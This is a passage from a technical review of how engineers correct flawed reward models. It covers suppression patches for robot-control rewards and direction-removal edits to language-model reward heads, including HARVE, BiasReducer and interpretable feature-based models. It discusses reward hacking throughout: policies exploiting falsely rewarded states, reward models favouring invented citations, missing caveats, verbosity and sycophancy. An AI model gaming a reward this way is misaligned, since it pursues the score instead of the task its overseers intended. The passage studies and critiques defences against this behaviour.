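$$g(L)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\exp\left(-k\,\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}\right)\right),$$

where $k$ sets how steeply the reward falls. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the researchers used $L_{\min}=0.07$, $L_{\max}=0.6$ and $k=100$. A state with an error of 0.07 or less gets a reward of 1. At an error of 0.08 the reward is 0.15, and at 0.10 it is almost zero.

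An engineer can change rewards throughout the model by moving the thresholds, without retraining. If she raises $L_{\min}$ to 0.08, every state with an error of 0.08 gets the full reward, wherever it is. Values between 0.006 and 0.01 worked well in Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, but a value of 0.3 made so many states look expert-like that the policy earned nearly the maximum learned reward while doing badly at the task. Malomgré and Simoens suggest lowering the thresholds if random behaviour scores well and raising them if the expert's own behaviour scores badly.

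Moving a threshold can't remove one false region on its own. In a small three-dimensional grid world, models with 5 or 11 autoencoders also gave high rewards to areas far from the expert's path. If the model reconstructs such an area as accurately as the path, any threshold that excludes the area also excludes part of the path. With HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the model recognised expert behaviour near the starting position but not much further on, so the robot stayed near the start. Lowering $L_{\max}$ could remove some of the rewarded starting states, but it also widened the gap to the next rewarded region.

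### Building a patch

To make a patch, a program first searches for states that break a rule but still get a high reward. It starts by sampling mostly around the demonstrations, then samples more around any flaws it finds and less in areas it has already covered. A reward counts as high if it is above a floor, which ranges from 0.05 to 0.70 depending on the chosen strictness.

Next, a verifier confirms that each state breaks the rule. In the main experiments, the rule is that every coordinate of a state must lie within the range seen in the demonstrations, and some variants widen that range slightly. The rule checks each coordinate separately, so a robot frozen in an odd pose would pass if each joint angle occurs somewhere in a normal walk and the demonstrations include a moment of standing still. The rule could therefore miss the motionless robot that Malomgré and Simoens use to motivate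 the method. Their algorithm also applies the rule during the search, so verification adds an independent judgement only if someone supplies a different check.

The program then runs the state through the autoencoder with the largest gating weight and places the centre of the patch at the resulting latent vector. The further the state is outside the allowed range, the stronger the patch. The new reward is

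$$r_{\mathcal P}(s)=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,r_{\max}]}\bigl(r_0(s)-\lambda S(s)\bigr),$$

$$S(s)=\min\Bigl(1,\;\sum_i\alpha_i(s)\sum_{j\in\mathcal P_i}\eta_j\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\|z_i(s)-c_j\|^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\Bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $r_0$ is the original reward and $\lambda$ sets the overall scale of suppression. For autoencoder $i$, $\alpha_i$ is the gating weight, $z_i(s)$ the latent vector and $\mathcal P_i$ the set of patches. Patch $j$ has centre $c_j$, strength $\eta_j$ and width $\sigma_j$.

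Suppose there is one autoencoder and the original reward is 0.9 throughout the area. A patch has strength 0.8 and width 0.5, and the scale is 1. The reward drops to 0.10 at the patch's centre, about 0.41 at a distance of 0.5, and about 0.89 at 1.5. Overlapping patches add up. If a second, identical patch is 1 unit away, each takes about 0.49 off the reward at the midpoint, so the reward there falls to zero instead of 0.41.

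MoE-GUIDE gives a completely unfamiliar state a reward of roughly zero, which is also the lowest reward possible. Zero therefore has a clear meaning, unlike in a model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula. But because the reward can't go below zero, a patch can remove learned reward but can't add a penalty.

Before the program accepts a patch, it runs a regression test to check that no state in the protected set loses any reward. The protected set consists of all the demonstration states. A Gaussian curve never reaches zero, so every patch would fail this test without a cutoff. The code therefore treats values of the curve below 0.001 as zero, which limits the reach of a patch to 3.72 times its width.

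In the worked example, the patch reaches 1.86 units. If a demonstration state lies 1.5 units from the centre, its reward falls by about 0.009 and the test fails. The program then narrows the patch until it no longer reaches the state, at a width of about 0.40. This protects the demonstration but weakens the correction, because the reward 0.5 units from the centre is now about 0.53 instead of 0.41. If the patch would have to be narrower than a set minimum, the program rejects it. At the medium strictness setting the minimum is 0.30, so flaws within about 1.1 units of a demonstration state keep their high reward. The process stops when further rounds no longer reduce the number of flaws, or after 100 rounds.

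Distance in latent space is a sensible measure only if similar latent vectors belong to states that deserve similar rewards. The evidence for this is limited. In Ant, the latent vector has 10 numbers, compared with 111 for the full state. Malomgré and Simoens counted how many regions of a typical neighbourhood size they needed to cover 2,000 out-of-range states. Latent space needed fewer regions than the full state space to cover 75 per cent of the states (192 against 322), but more to cover half (37 against 26). These counts measure efficiency, and don't show whether the states inside one region should all lose reward.

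As patches accumulate, checking all of them at every step becomes slow, so the method can look up only those nearby. With 10,000 patches, this reduced the time for 1,000 states from 175 to 2.5 milliseconds. In a separate timing test with 800 patches, which is closer to the numbers in the experiments, it gave no benefit. The lookup is approximate, and if it misses a patch, a state whose reward that patch should have lowered gets its old high reward.

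Even a well-placed patch may only move the problem to nearby states. Malomgré and Simoens describe six states in a row, where the learned reward is 1 in states 1, 2, 3 and 6. The task also gives 10 points for reaching state 6, where the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, going back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever earns about 100, while walking straight to the end earns about 13. If an engineer lowers the learned reward in state 1 to zero, the agent can go back and forth between states 2 and 3 instead. She would have to patch states 1, 2 and 3 together or, as the researchers suggest, let the learned reward fade during training.

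### Removing flaws from a three-dimensional grid

A small demonstration in *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) shows how many patches a badly overgeneralised model may need. To test the patching part of a wider system, they trained a reward model on points along a curved path through a cube, then divided the cube into 8,000 cells. They counted a cell with a reward above 0.005 as protected if it lay within 0.34 of the path, and as a flaw if it lay further away. They found 783 protected cells and 4,927 flaws, so about 86 per cent of the cells above the reward threshold were flaws.

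The planner started with the flaws furthest from the path, where it could use wide patches without touching protected cells. For example, a point 0.72 from the path had a reward of 0.68. The planner applied a patch with a width of 0.19, half the point's distance from the edge of the protected zone, which lowered the reward there to zero. After 12 rounds and 739 patches, no flaws were left on the grid, and all 783 protected cells still counted as rewarded.

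Adapting the width helped. The planner with an adaptive width finished in 16 rounds with 834 patches, on slightly different data and with at most 60 patches per round. A version with a fixed width of 0.05 hadn't finished after 1,500 patches.

However, the researchers tested the patched reward model on the same grid they had used to place the patches, so they could have missed flaws between grid points. The search did sample some points in between, near earlier flaws. Only 5 flaws remained on the grid after the eleventh round, but the search found 96 in the twelfth, most of which must have been between grid points. The log doesn't include a fresh sample after the final round. A fair test would use random points that played no part in placing the patches.

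The protection was also much looser than in the later experiments. A cell counted as preserved if its reward stayed above 0.005, and the planner could lower that reward by up to 0.10. A protected cell that fell from 0.50 to 0.40 would count as fully preserved. The planner tracked this loss only within each round, so a cell could in principle lose more than 0.10 over the 12 rounds.

### Returns in five simulated tasks

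In their later work on patching, Malomgré and Simoens tested whether patches also lead to better policies. For each of five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, they trained MoE-GUIDE on five demonstrations, built patches using the range rule, and trained a policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm. The policy received the task's own reward plus the learned reward. For comparison, a runtime version checked the range rule at every step and cut the learned reward whenever a state broke it. The table gives the average return and standard deviation over five training runs.

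| Task | Task reward only | Unpatched model | Runtime check | Patched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 78 ± 15 | 342 ± 2 | 352 ± 2 | 341 ± 3 |
| Hopper | 3,459 ± 127 | 3,540 ± 86 | 3,349 ± 109 | 3,544 ± 76 |
| Walker2d | 4,353 ± 916 | 4,146 ± 877 | 3,052 ± 1,085 | 4,535 ± 722 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,125 ± 657 | 10,646 ± 657 | 9,711 ± 626 | 11,091 ± 307 |
| Ant | 2,807 ± 1,149 | 3,974 ± 1,099 | 2,687 ± 1,241 | 4,816 ± 594 |

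The patched model had a higher average than the unpatched one in four tasks, but five runs per task are too few to be confident in the differences. The largest gain, 842 points in Ant, is only about 1.5 times its standard error. In Walker2d, an existing inverse reinforcement learning method averaged 4,580, slightly better than patching.

The researchers also reported whichever patch variant did best in each task. All five strictness settings tested had lower averages than the unpatched model in both HalfCheetah and Ant, so the gains in the table come from a different variant. Picking the best of several variants can produce an apparent gain by luck. If six variants had no effect and varied between runs as much as the unpatched model does in Ant, the best of the six would still score about 620 points too high on average.

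Other checks give little support for a reliable effect. When the researchers limited the number of patches to between 200 and 1,000 in four tasks, no setting differed significantly from the unpatched model. In Swimmer, a variant limited to 1,000 patches, with no margin around the demonstrated range, scored only 36, less than half the score with no learned reward. Malomgré and Simoens think the patches removed so much reward near the demonstrations that the policy had too little left to learn from. Widening the allowed range by one standard deviation raised the score to 191, well below the unpatched model's 342. In Ant, widening it by half a standard deviation gave 5,086, the best result of any variant.

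The runtime check did worse than the unpatched model in every task except Swimmer, even though it applied the rule exactly. This suggests that the rule is a poor guide to good behaviour. In HalfCheetah, the demonstrator scored 7,582 and every method in the table scored over 9,700, so a good policy there probably has to leave the demonstrated range. If the rule is a poor guide, patches may have had an advantage because they cover only part of the area it forbids. Higher returns also don't show that patches stopped reward hacking, since the unpatched policies may not have been exploiting any flaws.

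### Rules that the demonstrations don't contain

In a more controlled experiment, the rules were real requirements, and the researchers could measure exactly whether the robots followed them. Eight simulated four-legged robots walked through corridors in both directions. The operator's rules were to keep 0.13 units away from walls, stay near the demonstrated route, walk on the right, and keep a set distance from other robots. The demonstrations contained no evidence of the rule about walking on the right, since the robot was on the right only 50.6 per cent of the time.

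The patches changed the reward model much as intended. Among the states that still had a reward, the share too close to a wall fell from 18.9 to 6.0 per cent. The reward on the right of a corridor became 5.7 times as high as on the left. Malomgré and Simoens measured the effect on behaviour by using identical patches in every run and changing only the scale $\lambda$, with zero as the control. Robots trained with the lane rule walked on the right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in the control. The distance rule reduced collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot.

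This is the best evidence that patches can make a policy learn something new, because the control differed only in whether the patches were active. The averages cover eight training runs per setting. Enforcing the lane rule reduced task success, and when compliance reached 96 per cent, every run completed the task less than half the time. Moderate enforcement of the distance rule raised the success rate from 82 to 90 per cent, probably because the robots got in each other's way less. The wall rule had little effect with any method.

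The researchers also adjusted the set-up after seeing it fail. The distance rule did almost nothing with a required distance of 0.35, because a robot covers about that distance between decisions. When they raised it to 0.50, the same kind of patch removed two-thirds of the collisions. The adjustment makes sense, but an engineer would have to find the right distance for her own robot. Her results would probably also vary between machines. When the researchers repeated 832 runs with identical code and random seeds, 443 gave different results because they ran on different processors.

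In the sparse version of Ant, the patches conflicted with both the demonstrations and the task. The robot earned 10 points each time it passed a checkpoint. The new rules limited its speed, body tilt and hip speed, and about 78 per cent of the training states broke at least one rule. The runtime versions also checked the demonstrated range, so they enforced more than the patches did.

| Method | Return | Steps that broke a rule |
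|---|---|---|
| Unpatched model | 2.89 | 88.4% |
| Patches for all three rules | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Patches for hip speed, very tight | 3.30 | 70.4% |
| Hard runtime check | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Smooth runtime check | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The hard check reduced the learned reward to zero whenever the robot broke a rule. The robot trained with it barely moved, so its low violation rate doesn't show that a robot can follow the rules and still do the task. The smooth check reduced the reward gradually, and the robot trained with it did much better on the task with about the same violation rate. Malomgré and Simoens call these results exploratory. Most runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, the averages have no error margins, and training often started from states in the demonstrations, which makes the task easier.

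The patches had little effect for at least two reasons. First, they covered only a small part of the forbidden area. In a related analysis with slightly different limits, 1,063 patches noticeably lowered the reward of 21.4 per cent of the demonstration states that broke a rule. Second, they did not change the checkpoint reward, so a robot that leaned too far still earned its 10 points.

Results from the ordinary version of Ant, with slightly different limits, suggest that runtime checks appear to work so well partly because they make robots slower. Among policies with returns between 500 and 1,000, 69 per cent of steps broke a rule with the unpatched model and 19 per cent with the hard check. Among policies with returns between 2,500 and 3,500, the figures were 81 and 64 per cent. In this higher group, 77 per cent of steps broke a rule with patches on rule-breaking demonstration states, and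 67 per cent with patches built using the range rule. The latter was close to the hard check, although those patches were not aimed at these rules.

### Choosing between patches and runtime checks

For a simple rule such as a speed limit, a runtime check is usually better. It takes less than a hundredth of a millisecond, which is faster than looking up patches, and it applies everywhere, including in states that no search has found. When following the rule matters more than doing the task well, a check that the policy can't easily avoid is worth some lost performance. In the corridor experiment, robots had the fewest collisions under the strictest runtime rule, 0.21 per robot compared with 0.27 for patches.

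Patches did better when the aim was to raise throughput at the same risk. At 0.90 collisions per robot, task throughput was 3.83 with patches, 3.63 with a gradual runtime rule and 3.03 with a strict one. The advantage over the gradual rule is small, so softening a runtime check is worth trying before replacing it with patches.

The runtime checks in these experiments only reduced the learned reward. They didn't block any actions, so, like patches, they can't guarantee that a policy obeys a legal or physical limit.

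The strongest reason to use patches is that some judgements take too long to make at every training step. Malomgré and Simoens found that a program that finds body positions in camera images took nearly six seconds per image on one processor core. Running it at each of a million training steps would take over two months, but 2,000 suspicious states would take a little over three hours, and the resulting patches take less than half a millisecond to look up. A person who needs several minutes for each judgement couldn't keep up with training but could review a few hundred states beforehand.

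So far these savings are only a calculation, since the experiments used simple programs as verifiers and no human reviewers. The savings also depend on how many states need checking, which can be far more than the number of patches. In the three-dimensional demonstration, the search scanned all 8,000 cells in every round. With a slow verifier, an engineer would first have to narrow the search, for example by checking only highly rewarded states that the current policy reaches, and would miss flaws elsewhere.

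Patches and runtime checks both need someone to decide that a particular state is unacceptable. If people can only tell which of two behaviours is better, the correction can be learned from those comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this for hand-written rewards by learning a term to add to the reward for each transition between states. This term can raise the reward as well as lower it, whereas suppression patches can only lower it. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. They also point out that correcting a few transitions may be enough to recover the best behaviour. However, with a learned correction, the engineer no longer decides exactly where the reward changes.

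## Editing the weights of a language-model reward model

If a reward model favours a trait, such as impressive but made-up legal citations, an engineer can try to remove that preference from the weights instead of correcting answers one at a time. This changes the score of every answer with the trait, including good answers.

### Removing a direction from the reward head

Engineers usually edit the reward head $w$ because it is the last and simplest step in the calculation. Up to a constant, the score is $r=w^\top h$, where $h$ is the model's hidden state at the last token. If $w$ points partly along a trait's direction in the hidden state, answers with more of the trait score higher.

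Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, remove that part of the head without any further training. They start from pairs of answers to the same question. One answer is good, and the other, the "hacked" answer, contains a flaw that might fool a reward model. The method has five steps:

1. Pick the three or four types of flaw on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each type $k$, keep only the pairs in which the model scores the hacked answer higher.
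3. In each of these pairs, subtract the good answer's hidden state from the hacked answer's. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1. This gives the hacking direction $v_k$.
4. Find a set of perpendicular unit directions that covers the same space as the hacking directions, which may overlap, and make them the columns of a matrix $U$.
5. Replace the head with

$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha\,UU^\top w.$$

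Here $UU^\top w$ is the part of the head that lies within the hacking directions, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit.

If a head has weights (3, 4) and the only hacking direction is (1, 0), the part of the head along that direction is (3, 0). At strength 1, the edit subtracts exactly that part, which leaves (0, 4), and the trait no longer affects the score. At strength 1.25, the edit subtracts (3.75, 0), which leaves (−0.75, 4). The model then subtracts 0.75 points for each unit of the trait, where it used to add 3.

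Suppose the trait is a confident tone, and two correct answers have the hidden states (2, 2) and (0, 2). Only the first answer is confident.

| Strength | Head | Confident answer | Hesitant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 14 | 8 |
| 1 | (0, 4) | 8 | 8 |
| 1.25 | (−0.75, 4) | 6.5 | 8 |

At strength 1.25 the model prefers the hesitant answer, although the confident one is just as correct.

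Liu and colleagues chose a separate correction strength, $\alpha$, for each of eight reward models, ranging from 1.10 to 2.50. The formula multiplies the head's response to each hacking direction by $1-\alpha$, so all eight strengths reverse the response, although the paper calls this a stronger correction. At 2.50 the factor is −1.5, so the model penalises those directions one and a half times as strongly as it used to reward them.

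The way they construct the directions helps explain these high values. In every pair used to build a hacking direction, the hacked answer scored higher. At strength 1, the hacked answers' average lead across those pairs falls to exactly zero, and the good answers lead on average only above 1.

The second step is necessary because the models often handle a type of flaw correctly. Averaged over all the training pairs, the cosine between the hacked-minus-good direction and the head was −0.05, where 1 means they point the same way and −1 means they point in opposite ways. For the largest model it was −0.28, so the head already penalised that direction, and removing it would have weakened the penalty. Keeping only the pairs that fooled the model raised the average cosine to 0.24. The researchers take this as a sign that the filter isolates the right direction, but the filter guarantees a positive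 value. The filter also leaves only about nine pairs per type of flaw on average, and sometimes just three, to estimate a direction in a space of 1,024 to 6,144 dimensions.

### Gains and losses on RewardHackBench

To test the method, Liu and colleagues built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs covering 13 types of flaw. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers for 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each of these good answers to add one flaw, such as an invented court case or a reversed burden of proof, while keeping its length and structure. Three law students reviewed the results under the attorneys' supervision. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark. The researchers used 157 pairs to find directions, 79 to help choose strengths and 967 for testing.

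Before editing, the eight models scored the good answer higher than the hacked one in 68 to 84 per cent of the test pairs. Accuracy was much lower for some types of flaw. When the hacked answer left out appropriate caveats, GRM-Llama-3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher only 21 per cent of the time.

The gains on the targeted types of flaw are large, although the researchers' summary doesn't match their listed results. They report an average gain of 21.1 percentage points, but the listed results for the eight models give an average of 24.0. They also write that all eight models improved on the other types of flaw, but the listed results for three models fall by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

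They also tested the edited models on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. There were substantial losses that the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each of two models scored the better answer higher.

| Test | GRM-Llama-3.2 before | After | Skywork 0.6B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted flaws | 46.47 | 82.90 | 53.16 | 85.50 |
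| Other flaws | 84.81 | 84.38 | 73.07 | 77.51 |
| RM-Bench, all hard pairs | 53.03 | 56.59 | 56.90 | 62.04 |
| Chat | 31.78 | 64.34 | 26.36 | 49.87 |
| Code | 26.17 | 47.08 | 44.15 | 37.13 |
| Mathematics | 36.23 | 28.86 | 54.32 | 57.66 |

GRM-Llama-3.2 lost 7 points in mathematics while its average rose, and the smallest Skywork model lost 7 points in code. An engineer who approved the edit based only on the average could make the reward worse for the tasks her policy performs.

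RM-Bench is also not a fully independent test, because the researchers considered its results when choosing the strengths. In its hard pairs, the better answer has the plainer style, so an edit that makes the model penalize polished writing raises accuracy on them. The hacking directions overlap with style, with an average cosine of 0.40 with a direction for long, elaborate writing. An edit above strength 1 should reduce accuracy where the polished or confident answer is better, but the hard RM-Bench pairs include no cases where the more polished answer is better. RewardHackBench does include 100 pairs in which the hacked response gives legal disclaimers instead of an answer, so the more committed response is better. The main results combine these pairs with two other types of flaw, and the combined accuracy rose for all eight models.

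The comparison with fine-tuning also favours HARVE. The fine-tuned models trained for fewer than 180 steps at a low learning rate with the reward head frozen, and some barely changed. The largest improved from 73.2 per cent on the targeted flaws to 75.4 per cent at best. HARVE did better than this light training, but longer training might have closed some of the gap.

Removing only the style part of each hacking direction lowered accuracy on targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. The researchers conclude that the parts interact. But the head only adds up contributions, and a threshold could produce the same pattern. Suppose a hacked answer's reward is 2 higher than the correct answer's, with each part contributing 1. Removal at strength 1.25 subtracts 1.25 per part, so removing either part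 alone leaves the hacked answer ahead by 0.75, and the model still picks it. Removing both puts it 0.5 behind.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a policy on the edited rewards or use them to select answers. Their results therefore show only that the edited models rank prepared pairs better. Training would push a policy toward whatever the edited head now scores too highly, which could be the opposite of the old fault, such as needless hedging.

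### When an edit goes too far

There is direct evidence on strength from Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*. They subtract a direction $p$ from the hidden state instead of the head, but with a linear head the scores come out the same:

$$w^\top\bigl(h-\alpha\,p\,p^\top h\bigr)=\bigl(w-\alpha\,p\,p^\top w\bigr)^\top h.$$

In one experiment, researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to answers and recorded which level each reward model scored highest. They calculated the correlation between that level and whether the model could pick out the correct answer. A useful reward model should favour high confidence when it recognises the right answer and low confidence when it doesn't. The researchers also removed the directions for the three confidence levels, varying the strength of the removal.

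| Reward model | Unedited | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

At strength 1.0, the correlation doubled for the larger Qwen model but fell by more than half for the two Llama models. At 1.5, it was close to zero for all five models, though DeBERTa had no correlation to begin with. The same strength can therefore repair one reward model and damage another, even when the two are about the same size.

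This matters for HARVE because missing caveats were among the targeted flaws in all eight of its models, and every strength was above 1. The HARVE experiments didn't test whether the edited models still favour high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. The two studies measure different things, so the table doesn't prove that HARVE destroyed useful information about confidence.

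Overcorrection can also come from curating training data. Fein and colleagues wrote short and long versions of correct answers to school mathematics problems and compared them with wrong answers. The older DeBERTa model gave longer answers higher scores. Several newer models, whose makers had curated the training data to remove that bias, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing a length direction reduced the error in both cases.

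This method did not fix some faults. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the models could otherwise answer correctly, the models preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Removing an "agreement" direction could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. An engineer who tries to remove this bias therefore needs test cases where the user is right as well as ones where the user is wrong.

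The side effects on ordinary comparisons were small on average. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, fell from 70.1 per cent to 69.3 after the length edit and stayed at 70.1 after the edit for expressions of uncertainty. However, the researchers formally tested only whether the loss was less than 5 points, roughly the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. A loss small enough to pass this test could still matter in practice.

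They also used the length edit to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, but did not train any policies. On mathematics problems, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. On general prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. For those prompts, though, they built a new length direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics. How the hidden state represents length seems to depend partly on the kind of text.

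### Choosing corrections for each dataset

HARVE needs new pairs for every flaw. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, instead prepares a set of corrections once and chooses among them for each dataset. The corrections cover seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy (undue deference to the user).

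The method first trains an autoencoder on differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected answers. Training ties one coordinate of the latent vector to each attribute. The length coordinate, for example, should track differences in word count and move in the matching direction when a rewrite makes an answer longer or shorter. An extra coordinate absorbs changes that all rewrites share, to keep them out of the attribute coordinates.

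The next step is to find out how each coordinate varies with the hidden state. If $z_a$ is the coordinate for attribute $a$, the edit uses the covariance $C_a=\mathrm{Cov}(h,z_a)$ and changes the head to

$$w_a(\lambda)=w-\lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a.$$

At $\lambda=1$, the edited score no longer has any linear correlation with the coordinate on the training data. BiasReducer tries twelve strengths between 0.125 and 2 and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on 13,172 held-out comparisons by more than 2 points. This limit serves as a regression test, but the selection rule is also designed to use up as much of the permitted loss as possible.

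For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the reward varies with each one, ranks them again by how much each prepared edit would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. One version applies the top edit, and the other combines up to four edits and applies the 2-point limit to the combination. Neither version uses information about which answers people preferred.

That makes the method easy to reuse, but it also means the ranking doesn't measure whether an attribute should be rewarded. If people using a tutoring system learn more from long answers, a good reward model for that system will favour length, but BiasReducer may still select length for removal. An engineer therefore has to decide whether each selected preference is a fault.

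Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks, measuring how often the models preferred the better answer.

| Benchmark | Original | Best fine-tuning baseline | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The version with up to four edits improved every model on every benchmark, with average gains of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Across 35 combinations of a model and a set of test pairs, the edits selected for each dataset included the most helpful one 86 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 57 per cent if four of the seven edits were chosen at random. For GRM-3B, however, one fixed edit beat the selected combination on two of the three benchmarks.

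The largest gain, on Arena-StyleConflict, is also the easiest to misread. The dataset contains only pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. The gain shows that the edits reduced a preference for length and formatting, but a model that always picked the shorter answer, regardless of quality, would score 100 per cent.

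The limit on lost accuracy guards against this. For GRM-8B, an edit of strength 1 raised accuracy on the hard RM-Bench pairs by 22.8 points, while the strength that BiasReducer selected raised it by 9.2. An engineer who tuned the edit on the bias benchmark alone would have chosen the stronger one. BiasReducer takes the largest change within the limit, so the stronger edit presumably lost too much accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

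Unlike the HARVE study, this one includes policies, the small language models Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. It used one edited reward model, Mistral-7B, and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, rate the answers. When the reward model picked the best of 256 answers, the combined edits cut the share of needlessly wordy choices from 65 to 59 per cent for Qwen and from 74 to 62 per cent for Llama, while quality stayed about the same.

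They then trained both language models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The table gives the results on 100 new prompts after 80 rounds of training.

| Policy | Reward used | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
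| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The original reward made both policies wordier. The edit prevented most of that increase for Qwen, and Llama ended up less wordy than it started. This is encouraging because the policies could adapt to the edited reward. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker, since the difference for Qwen is only 8 answers against 4. Mistral-7B gained the most from editing on two of the three benchmarks, so the other four reward models might show smaller effects. The researchers told the judge to ignore formatting and length when rating quality, so the ratings wouldn't show whether the policies had stopped using lists or headings where users wanted them.

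The names of the corrections are only moderately accurate. On held-out data, the average correlation between a coordinate and the attribute it should measure was 0.55, so the coordinate accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation. When the researchers removed the training signal from natural differences such as word count, the correlation dropped to 0.17, yet the combined edits still gained 7.1 points on RM-Bench and 13.7 on Arena-StyleConflict. Higher accuracy after a "length" edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit removed a preference for length.

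An engineer who finds an autoencoder feature with a convincing name still has to measure how the score depends on it to decide where to edit. The autoencoder's decoder has a direction for each attribute, which it uses to rebuild the hidden state. Editing along these directions gained only 0.4 to 0.6 points on the three benchmarks, compared with 6.0 to 15.7 for single edits along the covariance directions.

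### Reward models built from named features

An alternative is to build the reward model out of parts that people can read and adjust. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use an autoencoder that expands the hidden state into a much longer list of features and sets all but the largest to zero. In their version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The reward is

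$$r=\sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. An engineer can raise, lower or delete one weight. Answers in which that feature is inactive keep exactly the same score, whereas a HARVE edit can change the score of any answer whose hidden state has a component along the edited directions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by multiplying the weight of the feature most closely linked to safe answers. Scores for good answers to safety-related prompts rose clearly, while the distribution of scores for all other answers hardly changed. However, individual answers could have swapped scores without changing that distribution. The paper shows distributions for only this one feature, and the team didn't report whether the edited model ranked pairs better or train a policy on it. The unedited model scored well on RewardBench 2, with 73.6 per cent, so the design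 doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much.

The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o named each feature after reading texts that activated it. The feature named "Ethical considerations" responds to advice against asking for sensitive information by email, but also to the stock line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." An engineer who doubled its weight to encourage ethical answers would also reward the policy for ending its answers with that line. Another feature, named "Derogatory and offensive", responds to advice about using aliases and living frugally. In He and colleagues' tests on other reward models, fewer than four in ten of GPT-4o's explanations passed. Before changing a feature's weight, an engineer should therefore add and remove the named trait in new answers and check that the feature's activity changes with it.

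Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, fix the names in advance. Their reward model first scores an answer on ten concepts, including correctness, verbosity, safety and readability, and then computes

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y),$$

where $c_k$ is the score for concept $k$. The weights $w_k$ depend on the prompt $x$, so correctness can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. Each concept score also comes with a variance, which helps an engineer see whether the model is unsure about an answer's correctness or only about its readability.

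She can correct the score for one concept in one answer, or change how much the concept counts. A network sets the weights for each prompt, so there is no single weight for "verbosity" to set to zero. She has to change the network's output, for example by multiplying the verbosity weight by 0.2 for every prompt, or only for medical ones. She could also strengthen a preference that is too weak, such as the 0.1 points for the right dose in the earlier medical example. Raising the weight on correctness would do this if the correctness score reflects whether the dose is right.

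Each concept score depends on the labels used to train it. GPT-4o decided which of two answers was better on each concept, so the "correctness" score reflects GPT-4o's opinion of correctness. If GPT-4o missed a wrong dose in an answer, the score won't reflect the error. The model is also trained on the concept labels and overall preferences together, so a concept score can pick up other features that help predict preferences. For example, the "readability" score might include some reward for length, and setting the verbosity weight to zero wouldn't fully remove that reward.

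Laguna and colleagues studied which concept labels to collect when labels are expensive. Choosing the labels expected to provide the most information improved concept accuracy faster than choosing at random, while accuracy on overall preferences was similar. They did not test manual corrections, so it is still unknown whether changing a concept's weight has only the effect that the concept's name suggests.

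### Adding written rules to a learned score

A written rubric lets the engineer add a criterion in plain language without changing any learned weights. A person, a program or a language model grades each answer against the criteria, and the total reward becomes

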